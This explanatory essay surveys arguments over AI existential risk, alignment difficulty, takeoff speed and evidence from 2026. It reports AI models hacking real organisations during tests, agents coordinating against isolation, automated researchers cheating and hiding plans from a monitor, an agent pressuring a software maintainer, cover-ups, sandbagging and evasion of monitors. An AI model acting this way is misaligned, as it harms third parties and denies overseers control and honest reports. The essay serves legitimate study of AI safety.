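Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about all three claims. Even if all three are true, people are safe only if acting on those truths would not harm them. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure, in which case a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with something that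 produces pleasure more efficiently. He suggested a compromise in which the machine uses the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and leaves the Milky Way to us. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they don't advocate it.

Häggström's argument succeeds for an ideal paperclip maximiser, but it shows less than he suggests. As he admits, his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine would have a stable final goal. People don't seem to have one. He puts this down to our confusion about what we want, but an AI trained on human writing could easily be confused in the same way. If so, nobody can predict from first principles what it would conclude after reflecting on its goals.

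The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Müller and Cannon say they could be wrong and that the risk is worth investigating, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly. Häggström thinks the possibility of the Tall Order should somewhat lower everyone's estimate of existential risk from AI, and his own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%.

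### Whether the goals would be strong or strange enough

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected objections of this kind in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She takes the risk seriously, so she had no motive to understate the case for it. Two of the objections concern the step in the argument where AI systems end up with goals that conflict with people's.

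Grace doubts that useful AI has to be strongly goal-directed. The standard examples are machines that judge every action by how much it adds to a single total. But a system can book flights, write programs or run a warehouse by following habits and local aims, without an overall plan for the world. Most people work this way and are still useful to their employers. Such a system might have no reason to resist shutdown, or only a weak one that it seldom acted on. The usual reply is that competition will favour systems with more consistent goals, because they waste less effort. Grace agrees that competition creates some pressure in that direction but thinks it is unclear whether the pressure is strong enough to produce the single-minded machines in the examples.

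She also questions whether a small difference between an AI's values and people's would be disastrous. Yudkowsky has long argued that it would be, on the grounds that a future without one essential ingredient, such as variety, could be worthless. Grace compares values to human faces, which are also complicated and also look dreadful if something is missing. Image generators learned to draw convincing faces from examples, without anyone having to specify that a face needs a nose.

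The comparison is more encouraging about what machines can learn than about what they would do with it. A generator that draws ordinary faces well might produce something grotesque if it searched for the most face-like image possible, because the search would find any mistakes in what it had learned. A very powerful AI trying to create the best possible world would be searching in the same way. If AI systems are only weakly goal-directed, they will search less hard and small mistakes will matter less, so Grace's two objections support each other.

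She also objects that the standard case seems to prove too much. Corporations can do things that no individual can, and their goals differ from the public's, but they have not taken over the world and killed everyone. The most likely explanation is that corporations consist of people, who have to be paid, can refuse orders and don't want to die. That explanation would not apply to an organisation made up entirely of AI systems.

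### Whether the subject is a distraction

Many critics of AI existential risk say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. A Nature editorial made this argument in 2023. In a 2024 blog post, Thorstad added that technology companies use the subject to look responsible and avoid pressure over their present products. Even if all this is true, it doesn't contradict any step of the standard case for existential risk, because talk of a danger can distract from other problems even when the danger is real.

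The argument is about priorities, and its most careful version is in the Noema essay. Richards and colleagues object to making extinction by AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because legislatures pass only so many laws a year and researchers can't study everything. They don't want to stop research on extinction. They also think the two concerns can require opposite policies. Restricting the release of AI models to the public might help prevent a rogue AI, but it could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies.

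Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into causal claims and find little evidence for most of them. One weakly supported claim is that fear of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. The evidence that politicians neglect present harm is also weak. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed the one that dealt with catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches and organisations' funding, had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose.

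None of that can show what would have happened without the talk of extinction, but an experiment can test how such talk affects individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

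This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures and laboratories, which have fixed budgets. People can read a headline without giving anything up, but a regulator who assigns ten inspectors to biological weapons can't assign the same ten to biased hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that there may be some trade-offs, and nobody seems to have measured them.

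The third argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, the Argument from Human Frailty, is that AI is dangerous mainly when people are careless, greedy or malicious. On this view, there is little need for separate work on superintelligence, since we already have reason to correct these failings. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the premise is false if it means that every AI disaster would require an identifiable person to behave badly, because researchers who each act sensibly could together produce something dangerous. If any disaster counts as human frailty simply because people built the machine, they say, the premise is empty. Someone would also have to study the disasters that human failings might cause to find out which failings matter most.

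### Which critiques would make the risk impossible

Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving AI as layers of protection, which helps show what each critique would achieve. The first two layers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, and the other two keep powerful AI from destroying humanity, so disaster follows only if all four fail. They calculate the risk by multiplying the layers' chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier layers have failed.

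| Chance that each layer works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Supporter of alignment | Supporter of a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The science is too hard | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Humanity bans the research | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| AI's goals keep it from destroying humanity | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| People detect and disable dangerous AI | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
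| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable because every layer has a serious weakness. Research could continue to improve AI until it is extremely powerful. A ban would need worldwide agreement, though each country would gain by breaking it. The third layer requires only that machines have no reason to destroy us, as with a machine that cares only about obscure mathematics. But companies have no use for a machine that ignores people, so they would keep building other kinds. Even if detection leaves only a small risk each year, that risk accumulates over the thousands of years they consider. A 0.1% risk each year becomes a 63% risk over a thousand years.

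*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) observes that this reverses the usual order of the debate. Most writers assume that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what could prevent it. This presses sceptics to say why they expect to survive. But it also makes the estimate too high if the list omits any way to survive, as the philosopher Leonard Dung has pointed out. His example is a world with many superintelligent AIs, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. If the moderate optimist gave this a 50% chance as a fifth layer, her estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high, because they think their list covers most plausible ways to survive.

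A critique rules out the risk only if it raises one of these layers to 100%. Chollet's would do so if it showed that no AI could ever become powerful enough to threaten humanity. His arguments against an intelligence explosion don't show that, since slow progress could eventually produce such an AI, and a large number of human-level AIs might be dangerous enough. Häggström's Tall Order would also rule out the risk if it were true and the true morality favoured human survival, but no one has established either condition. The claim that people could always intervene doesn't rule out the risk either, and Richards and colleagues themselves say that extinction by a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility".

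Müller and Cannon's objection is different because it challenges the argument's validity, and an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. If they are right, people who fear superintelligence need a better argument, but it doesn't follow that superintelligence would be safe. Svarc, Gallow and Thorstad show that power-seeking is less inevitable than many people assume, and Grace shows that weak or nearly correct goals might be harmless, but these points don't establish safety either. The distraction argument doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe.

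An argument that only lowers the estimated risk can still matter a great deal. If these philosophers persuaded the moderate optimist that the chance of an AI's goals keeping it from destroying humanity was 80% rather than 50%, her estimate of the overall risk would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%.

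## The dispute over how hard alignment is

Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years, accept that a misaligned one would probably kill everyone, and still expect a good outcome because she thinks developers will succeed in aligning it. She shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the stakes but is more optimistic about solving the engineering problem. This disagreement alone can lead to very different estimates of the risk. Suppose two people think a misaligned superintelligence would have a 90% chance of destroying humanity. If one gives a 2% chance that superintelligence will be misaligned and the other gives 95%, their estimates of the conditional risk are 1.8% and about 86%.

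Unlike the critics who say that AI couldn't take power or wouldn't want it, optimists about alignment usually grant that a machine with the wrong goals could be dangerous, but they think developers will be able to give it the right ones. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, made a well-known case for this in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", according to *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic.

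### Why alignment might be easy

Belrose and Pope compare controlling AI with controlling people. A parent or an employer can reward, punish and persuade, but can't directly edit a person's brain. AI developers can do something close to that with a model, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Developers repeat this a vast number of times. A secret plan to betray people would use weights without improving the score, so training should tend to repurpose those weights in ways that do improve it.

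Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of other thoughts don't necessarily overwrite it. If human learning can leave an unused motive in place, machine learning might too. Belrose thinks the argument holds for almost any AI whose developers adjust its internals directly, not only for language models. She also thinks that even developers who could only give an AI written instructions would be better off than people who manage other people, because they could run many controlled experiments on it.

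A further argument is that language models have already learned what people value. Writers on AI risk used to worry that nobody could write down the full complexity of human values for a machine. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander observes that language models seem to have learned this complexity anyway, and that developers can make use of it through reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In this method, one model grades another's answers against human values, and the grades steer the training.

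Alexander also finds some comfort in an alarming discovery called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, and the models became malicious in unrelated conversations. This suggests that a model represents good and evil as broad directions, so training it to be good in a few respects might improve its other behaviour too. But a small mistake in training could also make all of its behaviour worse. And a model could know what people value without caring about it, as a swindler does.

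Optimists also hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. Alexander considers the least intelligent AI that could solve the alignment problem. It might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since companies could run millions of copies and get the equivalent of centuries of work from them. If it arrives before any AI powerful enough to defeat humanity, it can solve the problem in time. This is his main reason for putting the risk at 20% rather than 50%.

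The plan could fail if the AIs doing the research are misaligned and deliberately do poor work, which is called sandbagging. Alexander replies that a misaligned AI would have a reason to do alignment research well, because it would want its successor to share its goals rather than have random ones. It would then have to do the real research and also fake a second set of results for humans, who might catch it.

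In the scenario *AI 2027*, staff at an AI company notice signs that AIs are sabotaging alignment research, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and those AIs align the next generation to their own goals. In the other, the company solves alignment during a slowdown of a few months. Lifland and his co-authors tried for a while to write a happy ending in which alignment took much longer, but couldn't find one they found realistic. Their failure proves little, but it shows how much their optimistic ending depends on solving alignment quickly.

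### Why it might be very hard

Yudkowsky and Soares think training selects for behaviour and leaves the motives behind it largely to chance. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but the taste served that purpose only in the conditions in which it evolved, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost no energy.

Suppose a developer trains two models. One always tells the truth, and the other tells the truth only when it detects that someone might check. If the developer checks every answer during training, both models get the same perfect score. Belrose and Pope could reply that the second model needs extra machinery to detect the checking, and that training should remove unnecessary machinery. But some of that machinery probably exists already. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July, reports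 elevated levels of "evaluation awareness", meaning signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The levels were lower than for some other recent models, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had undermined its conclusions.

Pessimists accept that developers can see and change every weight, but point out that seeing billions of numbers is very different from understanding them. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is progressing slowly. Developers may also learn from it how to make AI more capable before they learn how to make it safe.

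They add that success with weak systems may not carry over. Like Bostrom's pi machine, an AI might behave well until betrayal was likely to succeed, so it would pass even the controlled experiments Belrose has in mind. A better monitoring tool may not solve this. If developers train an AI until a lie detector stops going off, they may have removed the lying or taught the AI to lie in a way the detector misses. Alexander expects an arms race between detection and concealment. He thinks detection will probably win, but admits that a story in which concealment wins is almost as plausible.

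Finally, pessimists argue that humanity will get only one try at alignment. If a method works 70% of the time and a failed attempt does little harm, making three independent attempts instead of one raises the chance of at least one success from 70% to 97%. So two people who agree about how good alignment methods are can still disagree about the danger if they expect humanity to get different numbers of attempts.

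Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate depends on alignment working on systems that people can't supervise directly. They might be right, since each generation of aligned AI could help to supervise the next. But this would have to succeed several times in a row, and 1% is a very confident estimate without a detailed account of how each step would work. Yudkowsky and Soares are very confident in the opposite direction, but the possibility that training produces the wrong motives doesn't show that it almost always will.

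### AI systems that do alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the hope that AI can do alignment research. They conducted the study through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and built automated researchers from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. They gave these researchers ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and leaking private information. Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again.

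The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model behaved well in 40% of test cases before training and 85% afterwards, the method closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method that did nothing on one test scored zero overall. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

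The AI researchers improved the models on all ten problems, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements also appeared on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let the AI researchers optimise for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over in this way. Pessimists would expect training for a narrow measure to fail to generalise, but optimists can point out that several varied measures were enough to fix the problem.

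Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, each of whom had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the problems. Each person had up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The AI's lead over the best human idea was much smaller than its lead over the human average.

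The contest was also unequal, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The humans couldn't see their scores and try again, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which would have inflated it somewhat even if every method had been equally good. Perhaps more surprisingly, runs that started from a human idea did about as well as runs in which the AI chose its own.

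The safer models may also have been slightly worse at other things. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but with samples of this size the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. On an instruction-following test, scores fell for all ten winning methods, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, so the score probably overstates its success. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model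 it was aligning, at 156 points to 158 on an index of general capability, whereas a human supervising a superintelligence would be at a far greater disadvantage.

These results are encouraging about failures people already know how to measure. They can't show whether training shapes motives, because every test in the study scored behaviour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Nobody has a benchmark for a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on tasks where fallible humans have to judge the work because there is no objective test.

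The AIs doing the research sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, since the model tended to describe what it was doing in its written reasoning. A future model might not do that.

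Alexander worries that the parts of alignment research with no clear score are close to philosophy, and that companies mostly train AI on tasks with objective answers. Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, give some evidence on whether AI can do these parts yet. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (1 September 2026) reproduces the findings. The model was especially strong where feedback was clear and plentiful, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but below expert level on open-ended research and on judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

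Unlike the alignment results, METR's findings are evidence about timelines. They suggest that AI could not yet replace researchers in September 2026, although METR saw signs of faster than usual progress in some of the relevant skills. Alexander's plan depends on whether AI gains the missing judgement before it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, which a score on a deception benchmark doesn't help to predict.

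### What the incidents of 2026 show

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills, and it later found a fourth. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two forms of misalignment. The models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a task.

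Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have drawn strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from these statements. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers replayed parts of the incident and changed the evidence in front of the model. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission.

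This is strong evidence that misalignment occurs and that it can survive a company's checks. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. When researchers ran it on the old transcripts, the model's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use AI to supervise more capable AI.

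Optimists can point to the newer models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its successor and Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training caused the improvement in this kind of reasoning. But 30% is still high, and Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts a model's real behavior.

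The incidents provide much less evidence about whether misalignment would be catastrophic. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to conceal what they had done. The lack of other goals is only limited reassurance, because Bostrom's pi machine also has no goal beyond the task it was given. It is more reassuring that even Mythos 5 stopped when the target was unmistakably real, whereas the pi machine would have carried on. The models worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch, which is relevant to timelines because it is evidence of what AI can do without supervision, but it is not evidence of how well developers can align it.

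In the July attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, hundreds of agents took part together, according to METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, although OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from each other. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company worked out on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its agents had probably carried it out. Slow detection and unplanned cooperation would both make a more capable system harder to control.

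Some experimental evidence supports the concern about cooperation. Anthropic researchers found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. A company that tests its models one at a time could therefore underestimate how misaligned they will be in groups.

LeCun blames the Hugging Face attack on poor containment, and Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. But containment is a separate safeguard from alignment. A well-aligned model would not have attacked a stranger's computers even if it had been able to, so poor containment doesn't explain why these models did.

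The problem extends beyond two companies and beyond tests of hacking. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour in models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. It also cites a case outside the laboratory, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains free software, to pressure him into accepting a contribution from the agent that he had rejected. Simulations like these show what models can do when researchers try to elicit misbehaviour, but not how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

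Figures from actual use are much lower. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, apparently always to complete a user's task. That could still mean up to 100 attempts per million responses, which is tolerable if each is minor but might not be if one could be disastrous.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, explains that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. The decision is evidence that a leading company could not align its newest model to its own satisfaction by the planned date. It is also evidence that a company can find a problem before release and give up revenue because of it, which matters for whether society would respond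 in time. The decision doesn't show that OpenAI can't fix the model, or that the model would have caused a catastrophe.

### How Anthropic rates the risk

Anthropic publishes its own rating of the risk from misalignment in its models. For almost a year, that rating was some version of "very low".

| Published | Covers | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
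| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The first rating comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which considered whether misaligned actions by the models might contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic qualified the rating in 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. It had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and rare cases in which earlier versions of the model actively covered up what they had done, but it judged that this didn't make serious harm significantly more likely.

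The August risk report changed the rating to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted the next day. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic had become less sure that it would know if its models were more dangerous than it had thought, but it did not claim to have found that they were.

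That is a sensible reason to raise a rating. One of the incidents happened in January, six months before Anthropic rated Opus 5's risk "very low", and nobody at the company knew about it until August. The rating also rested largely on the reasoning that Opus 5 was no more capable than an earlier model and appeared no worse aligned, so its risk was no higher. If the earlier model's assessment had missed something, the later one would probably have missed it too.

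The ratings concern existing models, so they are easy to misuse in an argument about superintelligence. Someone could accept that the risk from Opus 5 was very low and still think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The move from "very low" to "low" also doesn't show that a catastrophe is becoming likely or that AGI is near. Anthropic's methods may stop working as AI improves. In its assessment of the four incidents, the company called the field "unsettled science" and said that alignment and security had to mature faster than capabilities.

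Some critics think alignment techniques are already falling behind AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that both are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. He thinks the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this.

The way Anthropic justifies its ratings gives his argument some support. The company claims, among other things, that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. This claim is about capability, so it would be reassuring even if the models were badly misaligned, but it is likely to weaken over time. In one test, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task without alerting a monitor in 22% of attempts under one setting and 13.9% under another. Mythos Preview did so in 15% of attempts under both settings, against the weaker monitor Anthropic was using when it assessed that model. Anthropic concluded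 that Mythos 5.1 wasn't significantly better at undermining oversight than Mythos Preview had been. If later models become much better at it, the company will have to rely more heavily on their being aligned.

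## The view that the dispute is still about speed

In 2016, people who dismissed the danger from AI could argue that advanced AI was far off, as Ng and Etzioni did. That is harder now, because many sceptics expect AGI within ten years or think it has already arrived. But the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues that the disagreement is "secretly still mostly about timelines", rather than about alignment or power. She makes this case in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post from early 2026 on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She suspects that many people who aren't worried give a very early date for AGI but a very late date for AI transforming the real world.

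If she is right, when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are still logically separate questions, but people's beliefs about speed largely determine how dangerous they think AI is.

### Years of progress per year

Takeoff speed usually means the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms hard to define, so she measures takeoff by how much AI speeds up progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average yearly progress that scientists and engineers made over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in those fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline rate would happen in each calendar year.

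People who expect a fast takeoff think that once AI fully automates AI research, it will improve itself within months to a level far beyond any human, while physical technology barely changes. They think this AI would then take months, weeks or even days to create technologies that people would have needed centuries to develop, such as molecular nanotechnology.

People who expect a slow takeoff also think AI will speed up its own improvement, but only as machines take over the physical work behind AI as well. The change would be more gradual, and people would see signs of it before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will either make research modestly faster or just maintain the old pace when progress would otherwise have stalled.

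In an invented example of the difference, the slow case starts at three years of old-pace progress per calendar year, and this rate triples every year.

| Old years of progress | One year after AI automates the work | Four years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 300 | More than 300 |
| Slow takeoff | 3 | 120 |
| No takeoff | 1.25 | 5 |

The slow takeoff still looks more like no takeoff than like a fast one after one year, but after four years people have the technology they would otherwise have had in about 2150.

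Cotra argues that this one number underlies many other disagreements. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rivals in AI. With a fast takeoff, its lead is soon worth about 150 years of weapons technology, which would probably let it impose its will on everyone else. With a slow takeoff, the lead is worth a year and a half at first and about 40 years by the fourth year. With no takeoff, it is worth seven and a half months. Similarly, a misaligned AI that can easily design both a plague and machines that let it survive without people could drive humanity extinct, but an AI that has made laboratories 25% more productive probably couldn't.

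Cotra told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is a pretty good chance the world will see something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050 rather than 25. That averages 400 years of progress per calendar year, but the figure would be much lower in the units of her post. She was comparing the change with everything since the hunter-gatherers, and for most of that time technology advanced far more slowly than it does now.

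Cotra's measure, progress in physical technology, shares an important weakness with economic growth. Kokotajlo argued in 2020 against defining takeoff by economic growth, because people could pass the point of no return before growth speeds up, and probably would. In Cotra's own fast case, physical technology barely changes while the AI that will matter is being built inside a company's computers.

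### Why forecasts of takeoff differ so much

The case for a fast takeoff starts from the number of researchers that AI could supply. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper argue that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its employees could increase its workforce 100,000-fold. If those AIs worked on AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

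This argument doesn't require a sudden jump. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress is continuous, but he expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but dangerously steep.

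Davidson's three years measure only what AI could do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he separates *capabilities takeoff*, the growth in AI's abilities, from *impact takeoff*, the growth in its effect on a particular part of the world. Deployment decisions and other bottlenecks slow the impact much more than the abilities. Robots may be one such bottleneck. *The industrial explosion* estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology every one to four years. At the slow end of both ranges, AI algorithms would become sixteen times as efficient in four years, while robot technology would become twice as efficient.

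Others doubt that even the abilities will grow so quickly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*, expects "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI will become central to AI research, but that adding agents and computing power will produce more and more repetition and waste. The newsletter's author considers this the most persuasive argument he has seen against an intelligence explosion, but still bets on one.

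### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow effects in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and warn that to view AI as normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They reject the habit, common among both optimists and pessimists, of treating AI like a separate species.

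They divide the progress of a technology into stages that run at different speeds. Slides by Narayanan illustrate the stages with software. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Much later, society may adapt so thoroughly that software becomes personal to each user. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Companies still have to make the product reliable, and customers have to reorganise their work around it, as factory owners once had to rebuild their plants around electric motors.

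This is also a reason to expect people to stay in control. An AI model, however clever, has no power over a hospital or an electricity grid until somebody connects it. If thousands of organisations make those connections separately over several decades, people can test each use, learn from failures and withdraw systems that go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions are enough to maintain human control, according to a course page from Aalborg University. In an outline that Stephens reproduces, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Their main recommendation for catastrophic risk is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand failures.

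The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the comparison with earlier technologies does not hold for real AGI. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argues that companies would adopt AGI much more easily than they hire people. Hiring is risky because it is hard to tell who is good, whereas a company could run another copy of a model that had already done the job well. He argues that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for such AI, and concludes that AI companies earn far less because their models are still much less capable than human workers. Patel agrees that the effects have been slow, but expects them to speed up sharply once models gain the missing capabilities.

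The idea that AI gains power only when people adopt it also has exceptions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, and nobody had decided to give them access to the company's systems. AI companies could also adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, because their staff use the models they build. The rest of the economy may still change slowly, but a system might be dangerous without being adopted there.

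Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned their view. Platformer reported that they still expected the transformation of society to take decades. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), the announcement of a January 2026 event, repeats that AI's effects are likely to be gradual. They are turning the essay into a book and plan to publish it in 2027, according to their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

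### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought together authors from both sides to write a joint article for the magazine Asterisk. The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

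The two sides' most important points of agreement concern "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. They agree that until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology, and that when it automates one part of a job or a research project, something else will become the bottleneck and people will move to that. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

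They think AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. None of them expects strong AGI before 2029. The median forecasts were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, all later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027*.

The two sides also agree on much of policy. Both think that nobody has solved alignment and that people shouldn't rely on it as their only defence. They agree that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that companies should be transparent, that independent auditors should test their models, and that governments should employ people who understand the technology. Both think a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. They also agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through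 the economy, partly because people learn about its risks by using it.

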